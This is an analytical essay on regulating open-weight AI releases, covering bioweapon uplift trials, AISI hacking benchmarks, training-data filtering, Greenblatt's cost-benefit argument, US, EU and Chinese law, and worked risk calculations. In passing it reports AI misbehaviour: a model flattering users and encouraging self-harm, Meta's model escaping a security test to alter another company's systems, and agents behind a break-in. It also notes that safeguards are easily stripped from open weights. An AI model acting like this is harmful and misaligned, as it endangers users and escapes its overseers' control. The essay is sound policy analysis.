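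So few people finished that the main result is compatible with AI doing anything from cutting the chance of success to a quarter to more than doubling it. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 19 and 40 per cent. With the rates they saw, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. They therefore pooled all the tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance. It suggests that AI makes a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62.

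We can put these figures into Righetti's chain of estimates, in which people without a biology PhD account for 0.0021 of the 0.0081 attacks a year. If AI made them 1.4 times as likely to be able to make a virus and changed nothing else, the expected toll would rise by about 400 deaths a year, or 10 per cent. It would rise by about 1,700 at the top of the range and fall by about 300 at the bottom.

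This calculation covers only the help that mid-2025 models gave novices with laboratory work. It leaves out any help with planning an attack or obtaining materials, and any help to trained biologists, who account for most of Righetti's expected attacks. The participants had only four hours' training in using AI, and a determined attacker could practise for longer. Forty per cent of those with access to AI never showed a model a picture of their work. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case.

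The trial counts against claims made in 2025 that chatbots had already turned novices into virologists. But it is weak evidence about a model released now, because by late 2026 people could download open models considerably more capable than those in the trial, and nobody has published a comparable trial of them.

### How far open models trail closed ones

The best closed models are usually more capable than the best open ones. The time open models take to catch up is roughly how long an attacker has to wait to use a new capability without a developer watching. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, measured this lag for hacking in July 2026. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* covers two Chinese open models, GLM-5.2 from Z.ai and V4-Pro from DeepSeek.

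In AISI's tests, GLM-5.2, an open model released in June 2026, did about as well on 70 short tasks as the best closed models from February. On longer attacks against simulated networks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it got about as far as a closed model from November 2025. AISI therefore estimates that open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. Open models are also cheaper. A long attack run cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, another open model, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

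The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) similarly found that GLM-5.2 was comparable to a closed model from February 2026 in hacking and to one from December 2025 in overall ability.

AISI's simulated networks had no defenders trying to stop the attack, and its results apply only to hacking. AISI also did not try especially hard to maximize the open models' performance, so the true gap may be slightly smaller. But two closed models made unusually large advances in April 2026, and AISI did not know whether open models would match them as quickly.

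The next leading open model, Moonshot's Kimi K3, had not done so by July. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that it performed significantly below the newest closed models, though The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that in August Z.ai delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because it considered the model so good at exploiting security flaws.

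Stopping an open-weight release prevents added harm only until a rival publishes an equally capable open model, so a regulator gains less when rivals will soon catch up. Even a six-month delay can prevent a lot of harm, though. Righetti estimates that a model crossing his thresholds for laboratory help and planning would add about 12,000 expected deaths a year, so delaying it by six months would save about 6,000 lives on average. Defenders can also use the time before a release. The journalists Ding and Anderson report that Z.ai alerted organisations to weaknesses in their systems before it published GLM-5.3.

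### Refusals and reported attacks

Capability tests don't measure whether a model will help an attacker who asks. SaferAI, a non-profit, tested GLM-5.2 on offensive hacking and on biology that could be used for medicine or weapons. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind two leading closed models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, but refused none of the tasks. Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish its hacking test, so comparing GLM-5.2 with Claude on hacking is probably less reliable than comparing it with GPT-5.5.

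SaferAI's finding suggests that GLM-5.2 may add more risk than you would expect from a model behind the frontier, because some attackers' realistic alternative is a better model that won't help them. Training GLM-5.2 to refuse harmful requests would have made less difference than it would for a closed model because, as CAISI also points out, anyone who has a model's weights can remove its built-in safeguards.

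Ding and Anderson report that the security company CrowdStrike said in October 2026 that hackers had used a DeepSeek model to attack organisations in 14 countries. This does not measure the model's marginal risk, because the hackers might have done nearly as much damage with another tool. People have also misused closed models for hacking.

The evidence of added risk is stronger for synthetic child sexual abuse material. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making it. If closed services were an adequate substitute, the people who make this material would have less reason to use modified open models. Their use of these models shows that offenders will seek out open models when they need a tool without restrictions, although this is not catastrophic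 misuse in the sense of mass death.

### Releases that nobody can take back

Casper and colleagues compare two OpenAI releases. In April 2025 the company updated GPT-4o, a closed model, then restored the earlier version after outside testers found that the new one flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. It could not have done the same with gpt-oss, an open-weight model that people were downloading from Hugging Face more than three million times a month. Removing a dangerous model from a website will deter many casual users, but a determined attacker can find a copy elsewhere, and the developer cannot make everyone install a safer version.

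A developer can release a closed model's weights later but can't take them back, so waiting for better information has some value. Suppose that a developer sees a 5 per cent chance that its new model would add 12,000 deaths a year, and that three months of testing would probably settle the question. Releasing the model at once adds an expected 600 deaths a year for as long as attackers find it useful. Testing it first means that everyone else goes without its benefits for three months. If the model were closed, the developer could release it, watch how people used it and withdraw it if something went wrong, so waiting would be worth less.

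The developer of an open model can't monitor its use in this way, so a regulator who hopes to learn from experience may learn nothing until an attack succeeds.

Kapoor and colleagues point out that many people run open models on a hosting company's computers, and that developers may be able to arrange some monitoring with the hosts. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, add that the largest open models need so much computing power and expertise that misuse is mainly a risk from well-resourced attackers. Z.ai, which publishes such models, helped to write the framework and so has an interest in this conclusion. AISI's prices show that renting a powerful open model is cheap, but someone who rents may leave a trail. Running the model privately is harder, though it will get easier as computers improve.

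### Leaving dangerous material out of the training data

If people can remove a model's safeguards, a developer might do better to keep the model from learning the dangerous material at all. Developers can filter the training text to remove documents about, for example, working with dangerous viruses. AISI's *Managing risks from increasingly capable open-weight AI systems* describes an experiment with such filtering by AISI, the research group EleutherAI and the University of Oxford. The researchers found that it could be more than ten times as effective at resisting malicious retraining as defences added afterwards, without much loss of performance in other areas. Casper and colleagues report that the filtering took less than 1 per cent of the computing power needed to train the model, though it also removed many harmless documents.

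"Ten times as effective" refers to how well the model withstands retraining. The number of attacks would not necessarily fall to a tenth, because an attacker may find the missing information elsewhere and supply it himself.

Developers also have to filter thoroughly. For gpt-oss, OpenAI filtered hazardous material and cut several biology datasets by about half. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability that had not had the same cut, and found that gpt-oss was about as good at biology as they would have expected without the cut. This suggests that the remaining data was enough for the model to learn the subject. Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can work for whole scientific fields, but that the result may depend heavily on how developers do it.

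Filtering training data is harder for hacking, because a defender looking for a flaw in her own software needs much the same knowledge as someone who wants to exploit it. The relevant material is also part of ordinary programming, so a model trained without it would program poorly. Casper and colleagues treat filtering for hacking as an open question.

Ding and Anderson report that the Chinese companies Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot have recently released models with weaker offensive abilities and stronger defensive ones, after the Chinese government proposed export restrictions. If independent tests confirm this, it will be good evidence that developers can at least partly separate offensive abilities from defensive ones. Xiaojian Li, who founded the safety company Fangcun AI, told them that removing offensive material from training balances cost and effectiveness well but can't eliminate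 the risk.

### What open weights are good for

A regulator who counts only the risk a release adds should also count only the benefit it adds. A new model adds little risk when an equally capable open model already exists, but people also lose less if the regulator blocks it. Both the added risk and the loss from blocking are larger when a release is far ahead of every other open model.

Scientists benefit from open weights in ways that a closed service can't easily match. Some safety research, including work by one of AISI's own teams, requires access to the weights. Companies regularly retire their closed models, and other researchers then can't repeat experiments on them. Closed models' safeguards also get in the way of some research. Kapoor and colleagues give the example of simulating how people behave online, including their abusive language, which most closed models would suppress.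 But they warn that some research needs more than the weights. Tracing a model's biases to their source, for instance, requires the training data, which most developers of open models don't release.

Open weights also protect privacy, because a hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patients' records to another company. The hospital can adapt the model to its own work, and nobody else can change or withdraw its copy without warning. Speakers of less common languages benefit when local developers adapt a model that its original developer would never have adapted for them.

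Open weights also help competition. Training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so without open weights most companies would have to rent from a few suppliers and accept their prices and rules. Kapoor and colleagues add that dependence on a few closed models could spread the same errors across many products, whereas open models are easier to vary. That advantage is smaller if everybody builds on the same open model because, as Tse and colleagues point out, its flaws then spread to all the products built on it.

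The best example of open models helping defenders comes from CBS News, which reports that Hugging Face used them to investigate the July 2026 break-in at the company after closed models had blocked its work. Open weights did not cause the attack, which came from OpenAI's own agents.

A developer of closed models could avoid this problem by giving trusted defenders a less restricted version. Anthropic has done something similar with Mythos Preview, which it gives only to selected organisations for defensive work. But a small company may not be selected, and a company under attack can't wait for approval. However, Hugging Face managed with models that were already public. A rule that covered only more capable future models would not have taken those away, though it might leave the next victim with weaker tools than its attacker.

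It is uncertain whether open models help defenders more than attackers overall. Zhang notes that an attacker needs only one successful method while a defender has to guard against all of them, and cites an early poll in which experts tended to think attackers would have the advantage in the short term. The answer probably varies by field, because software companies can often fix a flaw within days, while developing and distributing a vaccine takes much longer.

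### Greenblatt's argument for tolerating some dangerous releases

Even someone who expects an open release to kill many people may not want to oppose it. In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, Greenblatt (2025) considers open models that could significantly help amateurs to make biological weapons. He estimates that releasing them would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than keeping them closed with good safeguards. If each life is valued at $1 million to $10 million, the loss is $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. To make up for this through ordinary benefits, open models would have to raise economic output by about 0.1 to 1 per cent more than the same models would if they stayed closed, which he doubts they would do.

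He nevertheless thinks that the benefits probably outweigh the harms, because open models might reduce the greater danger that AI systems eventually take control from humanity, which he puts at about 30 per cent. Open models let people outside the big companies do safety research, and they make the public more aware of what AI can do. So he argues that people who worry most about an AI takeover should not campaign against these releases. He doesn't campaign for them either, because they would impose "a large tax in blood" for an uncertain gain.

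His figure of 100,000 deaths a year is a rough personal judgement. He estimates that Covid-19 killed around 30 million people and that open models of this kind would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points gives 30,000 deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about 0.33 points or some pandemics much deadlier than Covid-19. A reader, Vasco Grilo, calculated that 100,000 deaths would add about 4 per cent to the long-run average toll of epidemics. This comparison helps convey the size of the figure but doesn't show whether it is right.

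| Basis of the estimate | Added deaths a year |
|---|---|
| Pooled result of the laboratory trial, put into Righetti's chain | About 400 |
| Top of the trial's range, put into Righetti's chain | About 1,700 |
| Righetti, for a model that crosses his thresholds for laboratory help and planning | About 12,000 |
| Greenblatt, for open models that significantly help amateurs | About 100,000 |

The rows describe different levels of capability, so they do not contradict one another. The trial's participants could use o3, and Greenblatt thought there was perhaps a 35 per cent chance that o3 already gave amateurs substantial help when used skilfully. Since the retrained gpt-oss was about as capable as o3 in biology, his numbers imply that publishing it would cause up to 35,000 expected deaths a year. The trial is a reason to think this figure is much too high for the models of 2025, but it is less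 reassuring about later models.

The other half of his argument is more doubtful. Greenblatt expects AI takeover and other causes to kill perhaps 20 per cent of humanity on average, or about 1.6 billion people. A year of open release would therefore pay for its 100,000 deaths if it reduced that expected loss by

100,000 ÷ 1,600,000,000 = 1 part in 16,000.

Open research could plausibly reduce the danger by 1 part in 16,000, which would cancel the loss, but open models could just as plausibly increase the danger by that much, which would double it. They might, for instance, help more people to build powerful AI, a risk Greenblatt mentions. Nobody can measure effects this small, so the estimate of total deaths depends on a guess about whether open weights reduce or increase the danger.

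Greenblatt also accepts that openness would be worth much less if AI companies gave outside safety researchers better access to their closed models. The researchers could then do most of the same work without anyone giving attackers the weights. The public might learn less about AI, but there are other ways to inform people.

Less burdensome precautions could also reduce the harm. Greenblatt thinks that filtering virology data might cut the risk to a half or a third, and that much better DNA screening could remove most of it while models are at this level of capability. If screening removed half the risk and filtering halved the rest, his estimate of 100,000 deaths would fall to 25,000. He considers both measures clearly worthwhile, and thinks it would be unacceptable for a company to release such a model without testing it properly.

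However, he thinks open releases will probably do more harm than good once models can make AI research progress about 1.5 times as fast, or can survive and copy themselves without human help. He is less certain about models that greatly speed up the development of new biological weapons, but expects releasing them to be harmful too. His argument therefore supports tolerating open releases only below these capability levels, and a regulator who accepts it will have to check whether models are still below them as they improve.

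Greenblatt does not think a company should make this trade on its own. Publishing a model with a reasonable chance of being this dangerous would, in his view, be a "unilateral and aggressive action" unless an impartial and legitimate body, such as a well-informed citizens' assembly, had made the decision. He is right about this even if his totals are correct, because the people who might die in an epidemic have not agreed to take that risk for the sake of AI safety research, and the developer has a commercial interest in the decision.

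## Choosing among compulsory measures for open-weight releases

If a company should not decide alone whether to publish a dangerous model, a legislature has to decide what to require of the company. The table lists six compulsory measures, roughly from the lightest burden to the heaviest.

| Measure | Whom it binds | What it could prevent | What honest users lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing a risk assessment | Developers | Releases that a developer could not defend in public | Almost nothing |
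| Independent testing before release | Developers | Releases of models that nobody had realised were dangerous | Usually a few weeks' wait |
| Required data filtering | Developers | Some help with weapons, even after somebody removes the refusals | Some of the model's knowledge of the filtered subject |
| Staged or verified access | Developers, and anyone who wants the weights early | Attacks before full publication | Time, anonymity and, for people who fail the check, the model |
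| Liability or compulsory insurance | Developers, and perhaps hosting companies | Carelessness by companies with enough money to lose | Models whose developers cannot afford the cover |
| A ban above a capability level | Developers and the sites that distribute models | Misuse by anyone who cannot find a substitute | The whole model |

The order is only rough, because how burdensome a measure is depends heavily on its details. Cheap insurance is a lighter burden than six months of testing, but compulsory insurance amounts to a ban if no insurer will sell the cover.

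### What each measure can do

Publishing a risk assessment does not directly prevent harm, but it gives outsiders something to check. In *Beyond the Binary*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) criticize Meta for releasing its most advanced open-weight models without publishing an assessment against its own safety framework, although the framework had not promised one. A legal duty to publish assessments would fix that with little burden, but it would still leave one company free to release a model that another would consider too dangerous, a problem the paper also describes.

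Independent testers can apply the same standard to every company. They should test an open model as an attacker would use it, with the safeguards removed. OpenAI did this when it retrained gpt-oss, and a regulator could require it of every company. This is the better answer to the common objection that testing an open model is pointless because attackers will use a copy without the safeguards. *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) replies instead that people can strip the safeguards from closed models too, and that this is no reason to exempt closed models from testing.

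MacCarthy is more persuasive about Meta. Its closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a security test and altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of the next version, and he sees no sense in using that as a reason to exempt it from testing.

He also wants the government to ban models that fail. Without some such consequence, a developer could publish a model whatever the testers found. The ban would apply only to models found to be dangerous, and developers of other models would bear only the cost and delay of testing.

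Testers also need some independence from the government. In July 2026 the American testing body, CAISI, lost its third chief in about a year, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. The administration had removed one of them after four days over his ties to Anthropic. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow* reports that in June officials told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while they carried out an executive order. CAISI has since published its findings on Kimi K3 with AISI. Still, a developer might reasonably worry about giving such a body the power to block its models.

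Mandatory data filtering suits biology better than hacking, but writing a particular method into law is risky while researchers are still learning how well it works. A legislature could instead limit how much a model may help a novice after it has been retrained, and let developers meet the limit by filtering or by a better method. Among legitimate users, researchers who study dangerous viruses would lose the most from filtering, but they are few enough that a developer could give them an unfiltered closed version.

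Staged access gives defenders a head start, as Z.ai did voluntarily by delaying GLM-5.3 for two weeks. Under verified access, only people who have proved who they are receive the weights, perhaps indefinitely. This becomes less secure as more people qualify, because one leaked copy is enough. If 500 institutions held the weights and each had a 1 in 200 chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak would be

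1 − (199/200)^500 ≈ 0.92.

In 2023, Meta offered its first LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but somebody posted the weights online about a week later. Licence terms offer even less protection. Özcan and colleagues mention allegations that people used Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

Liability works best for harms that a developer can afford to pay for. If each death is valued at $5 million, the average epidemic in Righetti's estimates would cost $12.5 trillion. A developer worth $10 billion would be bankrupt after paying less than a thousandth of that, so the threat of a lawsuit would give it far too little reason to be careful. Compulsory insurance helps somewhat, because an insurer has its own reasons to inspect a model beforehand. If a release had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster each year, $1 billion of cover would cost at least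 $1 million a year, which OpenAI could easily pay but many university laboratories could not.

The White House considered extending liability to hosting companies. SAN describes a possible executive order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed security and accepted liability for breaches. Officials who feared the order would stifle innovation stopped it.

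A ban on publishing a model burdens harmless users, but it also stops attackers from downloading the model. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, argues that forbidding American businesses to use Chinese open models would do nothing about attacks, because attackers are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses. Nearly everyone affected by such a ban on use would be a false positive.

### What the law already requires

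Existing laws on catastrophic AI risk rely mostly on the lighter measures. The EU AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and give information to companies that build on their models. Article 53 lifts these duties if the model has a free and open-source licence and the developer publishes its weights, architecture and usage information. The developer must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data.

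This exemption does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes a model has if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Developers of these models must test them, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Systemic risk includes "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects on public health, safety" and society as a whole, if they can spread at scale.

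Some of these rules, such as the European Commission's power to make a developer recall a model, fit open models badly. The EU also has a voluntary code of practice to help developers comply. Özcan and colleagues explain that the code encourages developers to focus on pre-release safeguards, documentation and warnings to later users, because open models are so hard to monitor after release.

California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026 and makes no exception for open weights. It covers models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and its main duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Before releasing a new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved. But the law does not require outside evaluation or give the state power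 to stop a release.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, the model must provide expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commit a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evade its developer's or user's control.

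New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 forbade developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", defined as the death or serious injury of "one hundred or more people" or at least $1 billion in damage. Amendments in 2026 dropped this prohibition and brought the wording close to California's. Illinois has its own law on catastrophic AI risk, SB 315.

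The California and New York definitions depend on how severe an incident would be, not on how often such incidents happen or what share of a model's users would cause one. A developer therefore cannot avoid the duties by showing that nearly all its users are harmless. Likelihood matters only through words such as "foreseeable" and "material", which the definitions do not quantify.

California's definition also includes a limited test of marginal risk. It excludes risks from information that people can already find in much the same form in a textbook or any other source except an AI model of this general kind. A developer therefore can't rely on the exclusion by showing that a rival's equally dangerous model already provides the information.

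Fifty deaths or injuries is a low threshold compared with an epidemic that kills millions. A threshold this low is reasonable when the law mainly requires developers to publish documents, but it would be much harder to defend as the trigger for a ban.

In 2024, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models when smaller ones might be just as dangerous.

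In 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency of the US Commerce Department, recommended monitoring the risks of open weights instead of restricting releases. The *Public Safety* chapter of its report says that no model then available, open or closed, gave more help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons than the internet did. It also warns that future models might, and cites research in which people removed the safeguards from a Llama 2 model for less than $200. The recommendation was sensible in 2024, but it depended on evidence about models that are now far out of date.

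Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, describes a draft bill in the US Congress that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. FedScoop reports that a House draft would stop states from regulating the development of the most advanced models but let them regulate models after deployment. This would leave states very little they could do about open models.

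The AI Kill Switch Act has a similar limitation. According to Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026), it would let the Department of Homeland Security order leading companies to shut down or slow dangerous models. Such an order would not affect copies of published weights. Another bill would require developers to disclose information about their models, but it exempts fully open-source models, according to LegisLetter's *H.R. 8094*. If being fully open-source requires publishing the training data as well as the weights, most open-weight models would not be exempt.

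### The dispute in 2026

American officials worried about open weights for different reasons in 2026. Some feared that American companies were becoming dependent on Chinese models. Some objected that Chinese developers were copying American models through distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Others worried about attacks. Measures that address dependence or copying may do nothing to prevent catastrophic misuse, so each proposal needs judging against its own aim.

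The industry letter of 24 July opposed a ban. According to Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the signatories argued that closed models can also fail, in ways that outsiders cannot detect, and that relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. They also favoured protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This standard is reasonable for frequent, small harms, but if "demonstrated" means that the harm must already have happened, it would rule out acting against catastrophic harm until a catastrophe had occurred.

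Reports give different numbers of signatories because companies kept joining. The original version of Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) lists 25. Xinhua's *Tech companies, organizations urge U.S. support for open-weight AI models* (2026) gave 32 a day later, PPC Land then reported 77, and the Hindustan Times nearly 150. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) gave 235 on 2 August. By 3 August there were more than 270, and Microsoft has since closed the list. CBS News was therefore well out of date when it reported "more than 70" in the autumn. The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI* also mentions a separate letter of 22 July from more than 200 start-ups.

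The number of signatories is weak evidence about the risk, since many of them have a commercial interest in open models. But Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) reports that Google and OpenAI signed although they offer mostly closed models.

Amodei replied on 27 July. He agreed that open weights widen access and strengthen competition, at least for some uses, and called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good. But he doubted that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, especially in biology. He wanted mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, to settle such questions, and welcomed industry proposals to exempt less capable ones.

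The Hindustan Times objects that Amodei's remedies, which also include controls on chip exports and action against distillation, favour companies that already have computing power. Exempting weaker models would meet this objection for most start-ups and universities, but not for a small company that builds a highly capable open model. The Decoder's *US reportedly favors selective bans over blanket restrictions* cites a *New York Times* report that Anthropic and OpenAI were privately lobbying to restrict Chinese open models. Amodei says Anthropic has never advocated a ban on open weights. Both could be true if the company was lobbying for restrictions short of a ban.

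The White House's position was unsettled. In late July it reportedly favoured banning particular Chinese models rather than all of them. On 4 August, officials told American companies that open-weight models would be exempt from the government's voluntary testing programme, according to The Straits Times' *China’s open-weight AI models to be spared US tests, sources say*. Nine days later, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models Back in* (2026) reported that the White House was preparing to include powerful open-weight models. The White House finalised the testing framework in August but had not published it by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check which models it covered.

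MacCarthy thinks the programme is voluntary in name only, because a company that refuses to cooperate may face export controls or some other intervention. If he is right, the programme is hard to reconcile with Edwards's condition that coercive rules be clear and public.

China may restrict its own developers first. In July, Transpacifica's *Is China about to constrain open AI models?* discussed a Reuters report that the commerce ministry had met developers to consider limiting foreign access to their most advanced models. In October the ministry proposed banning exports of AI tools that can attack critical national infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Ding and Anderson report that "world-leading" language models could also face limits on deployment abroad.

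Alibaba has since released its latest flagship Qwen model without the weights. The proposal may have influenced this decision, but Alibaba had already kept its best model closed in the spring, apparently for business reasons.

In the United States, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act would direct the Secretary of Commerce to support the adoption of American open models, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10152 (119th) Congressional Activities*. The office of the bill's sponsor, Rep. Gabe Evans, adds that the Commerce Department would publish comparisons with models from foreign adversaries. The bill has passed a House committee. *Geopolitics can’t give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, accuses the bill's supporters of double standards because the government would publicise only the risks of foreign models. These duties fall on the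 government, so they raise little difficulty under the harm principle, but they would also do little to stop an attacker.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes giving the leading American developers the exemption they want from competition law, so that they can cooperate on security threats, including distillation. In return, they would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once each model had passed an independent risk evaluation. A developer could avoid this duty by refusing the exemption, much as an American laboratory can avoid the DNA screening rules by refusing federal money.

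The proposal could give honest users a tested alternative to Chinese models, which accounted for 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5 per cent for American models. But an attacker would have no reason to prefer a tested model. A developer that needed to publish on schedule to keep its exemption would have a strong reason to press the evaluators to pass its model. The Manhattan Institute itself concedes that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

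By late November, attention in Washington had turned to Americans' use of Chinese models. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) helped produce a joint report that found this use was already widespread and often hard to track. Its recommendations include building an American alternative, sharing information about threats and working with allies on rules. On the same day, AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) reported that officials were considering making companies disclose their use of Chinese models. This measure would be compulsory, but it is meant to discourage reliance on Chinese technology, and someone planning an attack would not disclose their use.

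### When misusers switch to another model

All these measures have limited reach, because a legislature cannot control every developer in the world. Suppose that the models a law covers would add 1,000 expected deaths a year, and that 60 per cent of misusers would respond to the law by switching to an equally capable model that it doesn't cover. If the people who switch are as dangerous on average as those who don't, then

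share of added risk removed = e × (1 − s),

where e is the share by which the measure cuts the risk from people who do not switch, and s is the share who switch. A duty that halves the risk from covered models removes 0.5 × 0.4, or 20 per cent of the total, which prevents 200 deaths a year. A ban removes 1 × 0.4, or 40 per cent, and prevents 400.

| Share of misusers who switch | Risk removed by a duty that halves it | Risk removed by a ban |
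|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 100% |
| 10% | 45% | 90% |
| 60% | 20% | 40% |
| 90% | 5% | 10% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

The table assumes that both measures make the same number of people switch models. This assumption is the only reason a ban looks twice as effective in every row except the last. A ban forces everyone who still wants a model to look for another one, whereas under a lighter duty some misusers might stay with the weakened model because they do not realise it is weaker. If only 30 per cent switched under the duty, it would remove 35 per cent of the risk, nearly as much as a ban with 60 per cent switching.

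The substitute may also be less capable. If it were only half as dangerous, a ban would remove 70 per cent of the risk, because it would remove all the risk from the people who gave up and half the risk from those who switched. But skilled attackers are probably the most likely both to find a substitute and to succeed. If the 60 per cent who switched accounted for 80 per cent of the risk, and the substitute were equally capable, a ban would remove only 20 per cent of the risk and the duty 10 per cent.

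MacCarthy quotes the reporter Tony Peng, who argues that an American ban would stop only legitimate companies and researchers, while bad actors abroad would download the weights anyway. Peng is in effect assuming that every misuser would switch. MacCarthy compares this argument to the claim that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, a claim that has not stopped governments from banning guns. The comparison is weak in one respect, because anyone can copy a file of weights, while a smuggled gun arms only one person at a time.

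His argument about distribution is better. Most people get large models from a site such as Hugging Face or run them on a cloud company's servers, and an American ban could reach those services. Some would-be attackers, especially amateurs, might give up if they had to search for a hidden copy and find their own computers to run it on. So it seems unlikely that everyone would switch, but nobody knows what share would.

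### Weak reach and international rules

A law that most misusers can avoid may still be suitable, because removing even 20 per cent of a risk does some good. For a model that adds 12,000 deaths a year, as in Righetti's estimate, that would mean 2,400 fewer deaths a year. Whether this justifies imposing the law on harmless people depends on how great a burden it is.

A measure that stops few misusers is hardest to justify when it is severe. A ban takes the covered model away from every honest user, no matter how many misusers switch to models the ban doesn't cover. If 90 per cent of misusers switch, the ban achieves only a tenth of its possible benefit. Requiring a few weeks of testing also does less good when more misusers switch, but the burden is much smaller, so a smaller benefit can justify it.

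Honest users can also switch to models the rules don't cover, which reduces what they lose. But the covered developer then loses those users to a competitor whose models nobody has tested. Over several years, this could leave a country with strict rules for models that hardly anyone uses.

These problems are a good argument for international rules. Suppose other countries adopted the same duty, so that only 10 per cent of misusers could still find a substitute it didn't cover. The duty would then remove 45 per cent of the risk, more than the 40 per cent that a national ban removes when 60 per cent of misusers switch to a substitute. Honest users everywhere would also keep their models. A government might therefore prevent more deaths by persuading other countries to adopt a modest duty than by imposing a ban at home.

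Amodei says testing would have to be global to be effective, so China would have to take part. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons may be possible because it is in China's interest too. MacCarthy would require any model sold in the United States, open or closed, foreign or domestic, to comply with American safety rules. He argues that exempting open models gives away an incentive for China to cooperate.

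China's proposed export controls show that its government is willing to restrict powerful models for its own reasons. But the tools that Ding and Anderson describe are for hacking and military attacks, not biology, and an export ban would still leave them available inside China. The two governments agreed in September to hold a dialogue on AI, as Reuters reported, but a dialogue falls far short of a common testing rule. The United States will find it hard to ask China for compulsory testing while its own programme is voluntary.

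## A worked judgement: compulsory testing or a ban on release

A government that cannot count on other countries' cooperation still has to decide what to require of its own developers. Suppose it is considering an invented class of open-weight models and has two options. It can make developers submit each model for testing before they publish it, or it can forbid them to publish these models at all. Every figure in this table is an assumption:

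| Assumption | Testing | Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths in one catastrophe | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| Value of preventing one death | $10 million | $10 million |
| Cost per year | $20 million | $1 billion |
| Share of the added risk removed | 20% | 40% |

The ban's cost is what honest users lose. The last row assumes that 60 per cent of misusers switch to a model the law doesn't cover, and that testing halves the risk from the rest. One catastrophe causes a loss of 100,000 × $10 million, or $1 trillion.

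### Three probabilities

The regulator also needs the yearly probability of an added catastrophe, meaning one that would not have happened if nobody had published these models. The next table uses three assumed values for this probability. Net benefit is the expected loss a measure prevents, minus its cost.

| Yearly probability | Benefit of testing | Net benefit of testing | Benefit of ban | Net benefit of ban |
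|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $2 million | −$18 million | $4 million | −$996 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $200 million | $180 million | $400 million | −$600 million |
| 1 in 100 | $2 billion | $1.98 billion | $4 billion | $3 billion |

At 1 in 100,000, neither measure is worth its cost, and at 1 in 1,000, only testing is. At 1 in 100, both are, but the ban's net benefit is about $1 billion larger.

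A regulator who thinks all three probabilities are equally likely should use their average, about 1 in 270, rather than the middle one. At that probability, testing is still the better choice, with a net benefit of about $710 million compared with $470 million for the ban.

### The break-even points

Testing pays for itself when the yearly probability is above

$20 million ÷ ($1 trillion × 0.2) = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000.

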